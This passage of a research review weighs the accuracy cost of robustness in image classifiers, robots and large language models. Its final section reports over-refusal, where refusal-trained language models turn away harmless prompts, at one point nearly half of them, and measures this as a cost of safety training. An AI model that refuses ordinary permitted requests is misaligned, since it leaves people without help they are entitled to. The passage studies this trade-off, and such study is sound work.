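where f(x) is the model's output. The loss on the left rewards correct answers on undisturbed inputs. The other loss compares the model's output on x with its output on a disturbed copy x′ and penalises any difference. Standard adversarial training compares the output on the disturbed input with the correct label instead. The number 1/λ sets how much robustness counts. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 in per cent, at the limit of 0.031 and under an attack of 20 gradient steps. The boundary error is the difference between the two accuracies.

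| Weight on robustness (1/λ) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3 | 26.5 | 64.8 |
| 0.2 | 89.6 | 37.7 | 51.9 |
| 1 | 87.0 | 44.7 | 42.3 |
| 2 | 85.2 | 48.2 | 37.0 |
| 5 | 81.7 | 50.6 | 31.1 |

As the weight increased, each additional point of robust accuracy came with a steadily larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 added more than six points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost. Raising it from 4 to 5 added only 0.4 points of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 points. The boundary error was still falling, but the natural error was rising almost as fast, so their total barely improved.

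On MNIST, with a limit of 0.1, the same range of weights raised robust accuracy from 91.1% to about 95.7% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point. The loss of clean accuracy therefore depends heavily on the task. These figures come from one method, TRADES, and one network per dataset, and a different method or more data might improve both measures.

### Do the classes lie too close together?

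A conflict like the one with the strips can arise only if inputs from different classes lie close together. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance between classes in four image datasets, including SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet. For each picture, they found the closest training picture of another class, defining distance as the largest difference in any single colour value.

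| Dataset | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from test to training set | Usual limit ε | Training-set distance as a multiple of ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 | 36 |

Two pictures can become identical only if the distance between them is at most 2ε, and every distance in the table is larger. To get this result, Yang and colleagues left out a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy pictures. They removed three of the 73,257 examples in SVHN.

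They then proved that such a gap makes a perfect classifier possible. Suppose any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, and the classifier chooses the class that contains the nearest possible input. An input shifted by less than r is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the classifier still labels it correctly. The classifier's scores also change only gradually around each input, which is the kind of smoothness that robust training is meant to produce.

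The proof assumes access to every input that could occur in each class, but a developer has only a sample. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements of actual datasets don't guarantee perfect results on all future pictures. They also note that standard datasets are quite clean and mostly lack pictures of dogs that look like cats.

Separation in a sample is also weaker evidence than it looks, because two examples with many features almost always differ a lot in at least one of them. By a rough calculation, if someone drew 50,000 examples from the task with 400 weak features, the closest two with opposite labels would still differ by about 2.9 in some feature, seven times the disturbance of 0.4. CIFAR-10 has nearly the same ratio, 0.212 to 0.031. The sample from the 400-feature task would pass the separation test even though no classifier for that task can be both highly accurate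 and robust. Yang and colleagues correctly point out that the classes in Tsipras and colleagues' task overlap, but measuring distances in a sample would not reveal the overlap.

Human vision is better evidence. If people can't see a disturbance, their answers don't change, so they are both accurate and robust. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, use this argument to conclude that accuracy and robustness don't conflict when data is unlimited. Tsipras and colleagues had already replied that people score lower than models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile details that people ignore. Human vision therefore suggests that a model could be robust at roughly human accuracy, but it doesn't show whether a model could also keep the extra accuracy it gets from fragile details.

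### Too small a model, or too little data?

A model may also be too simple to represent a classifier that is both accurate and robust, even if one exists. Raghunathan and colleagues attribute this explanation to Nakkiran (2019), but they doubt that it applies to modern networks, which can fit even randomly labelled data.

Experiments by Yang and colleagues support that doubt. Their adversarially trained network had 99.8% clean accuracy and about 93% robust accuracy on its CIFAR-10 training images, but only 83.5% and 43.5% on test images. The network was evidently large enough to be both accurate and robust on the images it had learned from. Its difficulty was with new images, which a larger network might still have handled better.

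Yang and colleagues recovered some of the lost accuracy by adding dropout to several robust training methods. On SVHN, dropout raised TRADES's clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Since both rose, the earlier combination of clean and robust accuracy can't have been the best available. On CIFAR-10, however, dropout raised the clean accuracy of standard adversarial training by 1.7 points but slightly lowered its robust accuracy.

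Raghunathan and colleagues explain how adding correctly labelled training examples can make a model worse. In a version of their example with specific numbers, the true rule is y = x₁ + 0.1x₂ + x₃, and the only training example is (0, 0, 1), with y = 1. Many sets of weights fit it, and the training method picks the smallest, (0, 0, 1). After the example (1, 1, 0) is added, with its correct value of 1.1, the smallest weights that fit both examples are (0.55, 0.55, 1). The weight for x₁ has moved closer to its true value of 1, but the weight for x₂ has overshot its true value of 0.1.

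Whether this is an improvement depends on which feature varies more in practice. If x₁ and x₂ both have variance 1, the average squared error falls from 1.01 to about 0.41. If the variance of x₂ is 10, the error rises from 1.1 to about 2.2. The true rule fits everything perfectly, so the problem itself contains no conflict. Accuracy is lost because there are too few examples to determine the weights, and the training method chooses poorly among the weights that fit them. Enough examples to cover all three directions would remove the loss.

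Raghunathan and colleagues' remedy is robust self-training, which other researchers had proposed shortly before. The method trains an ordinary model on the labelled pictures, uses it to label many unlabelled ones, and then trains a robust model on both sets. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that in linear regression without noise, and with unlimited unlabelled data, the resulting model has no more error on ordinary inputs than the original model, and disturbing the inputs adds no error. Neither condition holds for photographs, so they tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled pictures. The figures are in per cent, with disturbances of up to 8 on the scale of 255 and a 20-step attack.

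| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| Adversarial training | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| TRADES | 84.0 | 55.4 |
| Ordinary, with unlabelled pictures | 96.4 | 0.3 |
| Adversarial training, with unlabelled pictures | 91.8 | 58.5 |
| TRADES, with unlabelled pictures | 89.7 | 63.1 |

The additional pictures raised both accuracies for both robust methods. They also helped the ordinary model, so a fair comparison trains every method on the same data. In that comparison, the loss of clean accuracy fell from 7.9 points to 4.6 for adversarial training and from 11.2 to 6.7 for TRADES. Much of the loss therefore came from a lack of data. The rest could be inherent to the problem, or more data or a better method could reduce it further.

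Clean accuracy did not fall when training targeted rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about a tenth of the picture's width. Training on the worst of ten random changes raised robust accuracy from 0.2% to 73.9%, and clean accuracy rose slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%. A measured conflict between accuracy and robustness therefore applies only to the kind of disturbance tested.

The two groups obtained opposite results when they varied the amount of training data. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few examples, most clearly on MNIST, and reduced it when there were many. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrank as the training set grew. They describe a 2020 proof by Min and others that could reconcile the results. It shows that when disturbances are small, the loss first grows with the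 amount of data and then disappears, but when they are large enough to change the correct answer, the loss remains regardless of the amount of data.

Learning a robust classifier may require more data than a team can obtain. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that for any dataset size, there is a family of tasks for which a classifier with 100% robust accuracy exists and an accurate classifier is easy to learn, but every learning method averages less than 51% robust accuracy from that much data. These tasks were constructed for the proof, so photographs may not be equally difficult. Still, the existence of a robust classifier, such as a person, doesn't show that a team has enough data to learn one.

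### Losses that remain with unlimited data

If the classes overlap, unequal class frequencies can be enough to make accuracy and robustness conflict. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) studies two classes whose inputs follow bell curves of equal spread around two centres. An attacker can push every input a distance ε towards the other class. The most robust classifier is the one that would be most accurate without an attack if each centre were moved ε towards the other.

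When both classes are equally common, the best boundary is halfway between the centres wherever they are, so the same classifier has the best clean and the best robust accuracy. When one class is rarer, the best boundary moves towards the rare class, and it moves further if the centres are closer together. With centres at −m and +m, a standard deviation of 1 and a share π of inputs in the class around +m, the boundary lies at

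$$c = \frac{\ln\bigl((1-\pi)/\pi\bigr)}{2(m-\varepsilon)}$$

In an example that Dobriban and colleagues use, m = 1, the rare class makes up 20% of inputs, and ε is 0.5. Their formulas give these results:

| Boundary | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Rare cases detected, no attack | Rare cases detected, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69, best for clean accuracy | 88.8% | 79.2% | 62% | 42% |
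| 1.39, best for robust accuracy | 86.3% | 81.4% | 35% | 19% |

No amount of data or computing power would produce a classifier that is best on both overall measures. The last two columns matter more for safety. The boundary with the higher robust accuracy detects far fewer members of the rare class, even under attack. It scores better overall because it protects the common class, which makes up 80% of the inputs. At the cutting machine, "person near" is the rare class, so a team that maximised overall robust accuracy might make the camera miss more people. The effect can be even stronger with three classes. In another of the paper's examples, a classifier that never outputs the middle class is more robust than the one with the best clean accuracy, although 30% of inputs belong to that class.

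Real data often contains rare classes, so that assumption is realistic. The assumption about bell curves is less certain. Bell curves extend infinitely, so the classes always overlap somewhat. The conflict would disappear if the classes were as far apart as Yang and colleagues believe image classes are.

Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, derived a result that doesn't assume any particular shape of data. Let S be the squared change in a model's output under the worst disturbance within ε, averaged over all inputs. For regression, with half the squared error as the loss,

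$$\text{clean loss} + \text{worst-case loss} \ge \frac{S}{6}$$

and a similar formula holds for classification. The reasoning is that if the output changes a lot under a disturbance while the true value stays the same, the output can't be close to the true value both before and after. Suppose that every model with a clean loss near 0.01 has an S of at least 0.6. The two losses must then add up to at least 0.1, so the worst-case loss is at least 0.09. To reduce it further, a team would have to choose a smoother model with a higher clean loss.

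Making a model robust therefore lowers its accuracy whenever no smooth model is nearly optimal. In linear regression with independent, equally scaled features, the critical size of the disturbance is roughly the noise in the true values divided by the length of the true weight vector. If the limit applies to each feature separately, the critical size also shrinks with the square root of the number of features, so all else being equal, it is a tenth as large for a task with 100 times as many features.

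The theorem leaves open whether a smooth, nearly optimal model exists for a given real task. Bahmani also warns against generalising from simple models of data, and cites a contrary result by Javanmard and Mehrabi. They show that when a few hidden factors determine all the measured features strongly enough, the additional error under attack vanishes as the number of features grows. Photographs may resemble that case, since a few properties such as shape, position and lighting determine thousands of pixels, but this is a conjecture.

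### Dropping unstable correlations

Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, attribute the conflict to correlations that hold only in the training environment. They use "robustness" to mean stable performance when the population or the measuring process changes, not resistance to small, deliberate disturbances. Ordinary training rewards a model for using any cue that predicts the answer, even one with no causal link to it. A model that ignores such a cue loses accuracy where the cue was useful.

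Binkyte and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Laboratory results reflect the patient's illness and should remain useful at any hospital. Traces of how a particular hospital records its data may also predict readmission, but only at that hospital. Removing everything related to the hospital would be a mistake, because differences in hospital policy can affect who returns. A developer needs to know which influences are stable, but the researchers argue that observed data alone generally can't show this once a system has to meet several requirements.

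The paper tested the idea on artificial data, with one hospital held out. A model that kept only causally justified features did best on fairness, privacy and explainability. At the held-out hospital, it did worse than a method that used less causal knowledge and trained across several hospitals. The data came from a single set of equations chosen to make the conflict clear, and the paper describes the simulation as a proof of concept.

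The causal account also changes what counts as accuracy. In a hypothetical example, a model that uses the recording traces is right 90% of the time at its own hospital and 75% elsewhere, while a model without them is right 86% of the time everywhere. The second model is the better choice across many hospitals, but a test at the first hospital would show it to be four percentage points less accurate.

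The account also does not remove the conflict between accuracy and robustness in the task with 400 weak features. Those features reflect the true label in every ordinary sample and become misleading only when an attacker shifts them. When the danger is changing conditions, success depends on correct causal assumptions or sufficiently varied training data. If all the training hospitals share a misleading pattern, a method that looks for stable correlations may keep it.

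## How much accuracy does robustness cost in practice?

Theory shows that robustness necessarily reduces accuracy on some tasks but not on others, so the loss on real images has to be measured. The measured loss depends heavily on the ordinary model used for comparison. Papers on adversarial training usually report only the clean and robust accuracy of their own model, so a reader who sees a clean accuracy of 84% can't tell whether an ordinary model would have reached 86% or 94%.

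### 186 robust models and their ordinary counterparts

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) added the missing comparison for 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a ranking that lists each model's clean accuracy, robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and architecture (the design of the network). The models come from four test settings. Three limit how much an attack can change each colour value, measured in steps on a scale of 255. The fourth limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, with colour values from 0 to 1. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. In the table, accuracies are averages in per cent, and gaps are average losses of clean accuracy in percentage points.

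| Test setting | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to same or similar architecture | Gap, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | 98 | 87.5 | 53.4 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, length 0.5 | 20 | 91.8 | 76.4 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, 8 steps | 38 | 66.6 | 32.1 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 models) |
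| ImageNet, 4 steps | 30 | 73.1 | 46.7 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 models) |

These averages include models from as early as 2018, which few teams would choose now. The ten most robust models in each setting are also more accurate than the average robust model. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8 steps, they average 93.7% clean accuracy, which is 5.9 points below the best ordinary model, compared with 12.0 for the average robust model. The gap for the top ten is still 21.2 points on CIFAR-100 and 13.1 on ImageNet. Even these figures are slightly dated, because the newest model in the comparison is from 2024.

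### Which ordinary model is the right comparison?

The gap in clean accuracy between a robust model and the best ordinary model is what a team gives up if it could have used any model. The gap between a robust model and an ordinary one with the same architecture is closer to the effect of adversarial training itself. The two gaps can differ widely. MixedNUTS, a 2024 system that combines a robust and an ordinary classifier, has a clean accuracy of 95.2% on CIFAR-10, which is 4.3 points below the best ordinary model but only 0.1 points below the ordinary network that Bunzel matched it with.

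The second figure is doubtful because the match is approximate, as are 94 of the 184 matches in the study. Nobody had published an ordinary accuracy for the large network WideResNet-70-16, so Bunzel used the 95.34% accuracy of a smaller network from the same family. Another smaller network in that family, WideResNet-28-10, reaches 96.0%, so the substitution probably understates the accuracy lost to robustness.

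Bunzel reports two robust models that beat their matched baselines, by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 with the Euclidean limit and by 0.39 points on ImageNet, and describes a third in the paper's text that is 0.17 points ahead on CIFAR-10. Both CIFAR-10 results depend on approximate matches. Among exact matches in that setting, every robust model is at least 0.84 points behind. The ImageNet result counts as an exact match, but its baselines are networks trained with an original recipe, and improved versions exist.

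On CIFAR-100, the approximate matches seem to contain an error in the other direction. The most robust model there has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, and the paper puts it 20.21 points below its match, WideResNet-28-10. That implies a baseline of 95.34%, which is WideResNet-28-10's accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 is only 80.75%, which would reduce the gap to 5.6 points. If other matches contain the same error, the average gap of 17.5 points is too high, and the 14.0-point average from exact matches is more reliable, though it covers only ten models.

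The figures for the best ordinary models come from Papers with Code, whose leaderboards have only 20 to 22 entries for each CIFAR dataset. Bunzel also tried to exclude ordinary models trained on additional data, but this didn't change the best accuracy in any setting. The best model on ImageNet is CoCa, which its developers describe as an image-text foundation model, so the filter may not have worked. Some figure captions also contradict the tables. According to one caption, no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the tables give an average of 87.5%.

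A team can avoid the matching problem by testing one network before and after adversarial training. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, did this with ViT-B, a vision transformer (a network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches). With a limit of 8 steps, the network lost 11.2 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 22.0 on CIFAR-100 and 22.1 on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. These losses are probably larger than necessary. The network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 41.2%, well below the ranking's average, so other models have become more robust while losing less clean accuracy.

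### What the lost points did to a robot

A five-point loss of accuracy may rule out a model for some uses but not matter for others. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, using a robot that follows a person from about one metre away. One network recognises the gestures that switch following on and off, and a second turns laser distance measurements into commands such as "forward" or "left backward".

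The researchers trained the gesture network to withstand image changes of up to 0, 1 and 2 steps on a scale of 255. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 98.4%, 92.8% and 71.9% respectively. In seven test scenarios, the robot wrongly switched mode twice at limits of 0 and 1, and 18 times at a limit of 2. Losing the first 5.6 percentage points of accuracy therefore had no visible effect on the robot's behaviour, but losing the next 21 made it unreliable. A two-step change is too small for people to see, so the robot became unusable before it had much protection.

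The researchers trained the second network with a stricter method related to adversarial training, which provably prevents the network from outputting a forward command when the laser detects an object within 20 centimetres. The ordinary network had no such guarantee, and an attack made it choose "forward" with a large object 10 centimetres away. But it passed all seven driving scenarios, while networks with increasingly strict guarantees passed five, four and none. With the two milder guarantees, every failure happened while the robot was moving forward, which is the movement the guarantee restricts. This was a small test, with seven scenarios and one robot.

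### What narrows the gap

Larger networks can reduce the accuracy lost to robustness. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022) tested five proposed improvements on the same robot, using 456 models. It cites a proof by Bubeck and Sellke that fitting n examples with d features each takes about n adjustable numbers, but fitting them smoothly takes at least n × d. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures of 3,072 colour values each, n × d is about 154 million, nearly twice the number of adjustable numbers in ViT-B.

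The gesture experiment gave the most encouraging results. The table covers vision transformers trained with a limit of 8 steps and adversarial weight perturbation, a method that disturbs both the pictures and the network's weights during training. It shows their accuracy on newly collected pictures and their robust accuracy on the original validation pictures, both in per cent.

| Network | Size (million weights) | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, robust training | Robust accuracy, robust training |
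|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small | 22 | 94.1 | 66.6 | 61.4 |
| ViT-Base | 86 | 82.3 | 80.0 | 76.0 |
| ViT-Large | 304 | 85.9 | 88.9 | 89.7 |

The largest network was three points more accurate after robust training than after ordinary training, though results varied by about that much between runs. It was still five points less accurate than the best network with ordinary training, which was the smallest of the three. The attack was also weaker than AutoAttack. After the same robust training, three ResNets, an older type of network, with 24 to 58 million weights scored about 41%, roughly what a classifier would score by always answering "idle".

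Lechner and colleagues concluded that the loss of accuracy still outweighed the improvements by an order of magnitude. The result for ViT-Large suggests a milder conclusion, but theirs fits the navigation task. The best network with a guarantee reached 78.7% on that task, while the best ordinary networks reached 85.7%. Earlier trials had suggested that the robot needs 80%. Making the network 16 times larger added only a few percentage points.

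Model size also made little difference to the loss of clean accuracy when Wang and colleagues used standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10. A transformer with 21 million weights lost 11.4 points, and one with 85 million (ViT-B) lost 11.2. Updating only the 4% or so of weights that matter most for robustness saved memory and slightly raised ViT-B's robust accuracy, but it lowered clean accuracy by another 2.5 points.

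The evidence is clearer that more training data helps preserve accuracy. In the experiment by Raghunathan and colleagues, adding half a million unlabelled pictures reduced the loss of clean accuracy by about 40%. Roughly a quarter of the CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel examined use additional data. Developers can also produce synthetic pictures with an image generator, as Sehwag and colleagues did in 2022 and Wang, Pang and colleagues did in 2023. The average clean accuracy of new robust models for CIFAR-10 rose from 87.5% in 2022 to 93.2% in 2023, then fell to 91.4% in 2024. These yearly averages can't separate the effect of synthetic pictures from that of larger networks or better training methods.

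Combined systems such as MixedNUTS run a robust and an ordinary classifier on the same picture and mix their outputs. In the simplest version, the system takes a weighted average of the two sets of class probabilities, with a share a for the robust classifier. Suppose an attack makes the ordinary classifier completely certain of a wrong class. The combined answer is still right if the robust classifier prefers the correct class by a margin of more than

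$$\frac{1-a}{a}$$

With a = 0.6, the margin has to exceed 0.67. On an undisturbed picture, if the robust classifier is wrong by less than 0.67, an ordinary classifier that is certain of the correct class can correct the error. The method therefore needs a robust classifier that has high confidence when it is right under attack and low confidence when it is wrong on undisturbed pictures. MixedNUTS uses a nonlinear mixture and requires no further training. However, the system has to run two networks on every picture, which could be too slow for the camera at the cutting machine.

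### Natural changes of input

Lechner and colleagues also trained networks to steer a simulated car on images from summer and winter. Most ordinary networks completed all 200 test runs in those seasons without leaving the road. Adversarial training with large limits on the size of the disturbances made every network unsafe. It also made driving worse in autumn and at night, which were missing from the training data. Ordinary networks did best over all four conditions, so robustness to tiny worst-case disturbances did not carry over to a change of season.

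*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found a similar pattern. The natural changes to the test images included a newly collected version of the test set, objects in unusual scenes and frames from videos. Models with higher accuracy on the standard test were almost always more accurate on the new images too. For the new version of the test set, a line fitted to the ordinary models' accuracy on the standard test explained nearly all the variation in their accuracy on the new one.

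Because of this regularity, a model may do better on new pictures simply because it is more accurate in general. Taori and colleagues therefore use two measures to separate robustness from accuracy. Effective robustness is the accuracy on the new pictures minus the accuracy that the line predicts from the standard test:

$$\rho = \text{accuracy on new pictures} - \beta(\text{standard accuracy})$$

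Here β is the accuracy predicted from the line. Relative robustness is the change in accuracy on the new pictures compared with the same model without the mitigation. A useful mitigation should improve both effective and relative robustness. When the test used the worst frame among similar neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one dataset and 4.9 on another. But for the ResNet50 networks, average relative robustness was −8.5 and −0.7 points, so they recognised fewer of these frames than the ordinary network did. Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that improved effective robustness under several natural changes, and even that didn't always work.

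*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to more than 3,000 models and to tasks such as classifying satellite images and identifying wild animals. In most cases, accuracy on the original data again predicted accuracy on the new data. Stronger regularisation, longer training or more examples of the same kind changed both accuracies together, but did not make a model more accurate on the new data than its accuracy on the original data predicted.

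They also offer a simplified explanation, in which the change of conditions weakens the signal in the data and shifts it in a random direction. With many features, the random part almost cancels out, and

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) \approx s\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{original accuracy})$$

where s is the same for every model. If s = 0.7, a model with 84% original accuracy drops to about 76%, and one with 98% drops to about 92%. The better model stays better. The argument fails if an opponent who knows the models chooses the direction of the shift, as in an adversarial attack. That helps to explain why accuracy is a good guide to performance under natural changes and a poor one to performance under attack.

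Some natural changes break the pattern too. Models that were all 95% accurate at the original hospitals scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on tissue images from a hospital outside the training data. The line explained only 44% of the variation between models on CIFAR-10 pictures with Gaussian noise, but 93% when Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same statistical structure as the pictures.

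Later work found exceptions where the training data contains a misleading cue. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) studied coloured digits whose colour usually indicates the label. When some training labels were wrong and the models fitted them all, models with higher accuracy on the original data did worse on the new data. Early stopping restored the usual pattern. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) compared accuracy across subpopulations when the data contained such a cue, and found a moon-shaped curve instead of a line. The cue also disrupted a popular method that predicts accuracy on new, unlabelled data from how often two models give the same answer. Agreement stayed higher than accuracy, so a team using this method could overestimate how well its model will do.

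The usual pattern extends beyond images. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) treats it as so common among language models that the study removes the effect of accuracy on the original task before comparing results on new tasks.

### The price of each kind of robustness

Recent results from Wang and colleagues allow a direct comparison of natural and adversarial disturbances on the same network. The table gives ViT-B's percentage accuracy on unaltered pictures, on pictures with corruptions such as noise and blur at the highest severity, and under AutoAttack with a limit of 8 steps.

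| Dataset | Training | Unaltered | Corrupted | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 96.3 | 77.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 85.0 | 69.6 | 41.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 86.1 | 55.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 64.1 | 43.8 | 22.6 |
| TinyImageNet | Ordinary | 80.9 | 35.2 | 0.0 |
| TinyImageNet | Adversarial | 58.8 | 19.5 | 14.9 |

On CIFAR-10, corrupting the pictures lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by 15 points and the ordinary network's by 19, but the adversarially trained network was still seven points less accurate on the corrupted pictures.

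Protecting against tiny worst-case changes lowers accuracy by an average of 4 to 14 points in the exact matches, and by more in some tests of a single network. Guarantees can reduce performance even further, as the robot's failed scenarios show. Robustness to natural changes usually doesn't reduce accuracy, because better training and more varied data tend to improve it under both old and new conditions. Protecting a rare group from a misleading cue has an intermediate effect, lowering average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points in the experiments by Sagawa and colleagues.

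At the cutting machine, dust is a more likely danger than an attacker. Adversarial training could make the camera less accurate on both clear and dusty pictures, so the team should first try adding dusty pictures to the training data and compare the models' accuracy on new pictures taken in dust.

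## What do safety measures cost in large language models?

A large language model writes text in reply to a request, and the skill that helps a biologist or a programmer can also help someone planning harm. The main hazard is therefore a request for something dangerous, such as help with a weapon, and the usual mitigation is to make the model refuse.

Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples that pair harmful requests with refusals. This adds little to the cost of running the model. But the model uses the same weights for refusals, mathematics and programming, so changing them can weaken its reasoning. The model may also learn to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which is called over-refusal.

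Developers can also leave the model unchanged and add a separate classifier that reads requests and answers and stops an exchange when it detects something harmful. Requests that pass get the same answers as before, so the model's reasoning doesn't get worse. However, the classifier blocks some harmless requests and needs additional computing power. It also delays the answer if it has to read all of it before the user sees any. Large commercial services combine both kinds of safeguard, and a user who gets a refusal often can't tell which one caused it.

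### The safety tax on reasoning

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured in *Safety Tax* how refusal training affects reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Their main test used s1.1-32B, a model with 32 billion weights. They fine-tuned it with five passes over 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, and compared two sets of examples. DirectRefusal puts a short, fixed piece of reasoning before each refusal, while the reasoning in SafeChain is long and specific to the request.

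The researchers then gave each model three reasoning tests: AIME24 (30 competition mathematics problems), GPQA (multiple-choice science questions at doctoral level) and MATH500 (500 mathematics problems). They also sent each model 1,000 new harmful requests and had another model judge how many of the answers were harmful. All figures are in per cent.

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
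|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B (baseline model) | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| With DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| With SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered reasoning accuracy by 31 points and left the model worse than it had been before its reasoning training. This is probably because 1,000 examples of brief, fixed reasoning taught the model to reason briefly about everything. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only seven points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the requests.

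Results from two other reasoning models suggest that the loss depends on how well the safety data match the model. On GPQA, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost 15 points with DirectRefusal but only one with SafeChain, though SafeChain reduced its harmful answers only modestly, from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suspect that SafeChain disturbed this model less because its examples came from a related DeepSeek model. LIMO32B lost eight points with SafeChain without becoming safer, as its harmful answers rose slightly from 29.5% to 30.5%.

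SafeChain's developers had earlier reported that their data could improve reasoning on some tests. Huang and colleagues found the opposite and concluded that the conflict between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. However, their simple method used only safety examples in the second stage, with no mathematics to maintain the model's reasoning ability.

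### Can better training avoid the loss?

Two surveys differ on whether safety measures always reduce a model's general performance. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as an inevitable sacrifice of general performance and reports that a slight loss remains even with methods meant to prevent it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) attributes the losses to particular training and testing methods, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a trade-off.

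Measurements inside two models suggest that reasoning and safety conflict slightly. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) represents a model's internal state as a point in a space with many dimensions. One direction in that space marks refusals, and another separates correct from incorrect reasoning. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. In the middle and deep layers, the cosine for these two directions was consistently negative, with an average size of about 0.13. Better reasoning moved the models slightly away from refusal, but most of the change was unrelated to safety. A training method that removes only the conflicting part could keep most of the improvement in reasoning.

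Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, developed such a method. At each training step, it computes the change in the weights that would most improve safety, g_s, and the change that would most improve reasoning, g_r. If the two conflict, so that their product g_s·g_r is negative, the method replaces g_s with

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{g_s\cdot g_r}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r$$

Suppose there are only two weights, with g_r = (1, 0) and g_s = (−0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is −0.6, and the corrected safety step is (0, 0.8). This step no longer moves the first weight in the direction that harms reasoning, and it keeps 80% of the original step's length. The correction is exact only for very small steps, so some loss can still build up over a long training run. Sun and colleagues also mix mathematics, programming and general questions into the safety training.

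One safety method was tested on versions of DeepSeek-R1, using five benchmarks for mathematics, programming and knowledge. The average score of the version with 14 billion weights rose from 73.4% to 73.8%. The score of the 7-billion-weight version fell from 65.5% to 64.8%, while three rival safety methods lowered it by between 2.0 and 5.6 points. On the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU fell by 1.3 points.

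The 7-billion-parameter model's average changed little, but its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, dropped from 39.8% to 33.7%. Small gains on other tests made up for less than half of that loss. The model's average refusal rate on three sets of harmless prompts also rose from 4.7% to 47.7%. Sun and colleagues then expanded the training to include harmless prompts that look harmful, which reduced the refusal rate to 22.3% but lowered the average safety score from 99.0% to 96.1%. Judging by the matching safety scores, the good reasoning results came from the version that refused nearly half the harmless prompts.

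Other researchers have changed the training examples or protected particular weights. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several such attempts, including one that freezes the weights most important for reasoning. *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) added a term to its safety training that penalises mismatches between the safety of the reasoning and the safety of the answer, which raised scores on all four general reasoning tests. Because this result compares two versions of the safety training, it shows that more safety training need not weaken reasoning further, but it doesn't show whether the first version had already weakened it.

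### How testers measure over-refusal

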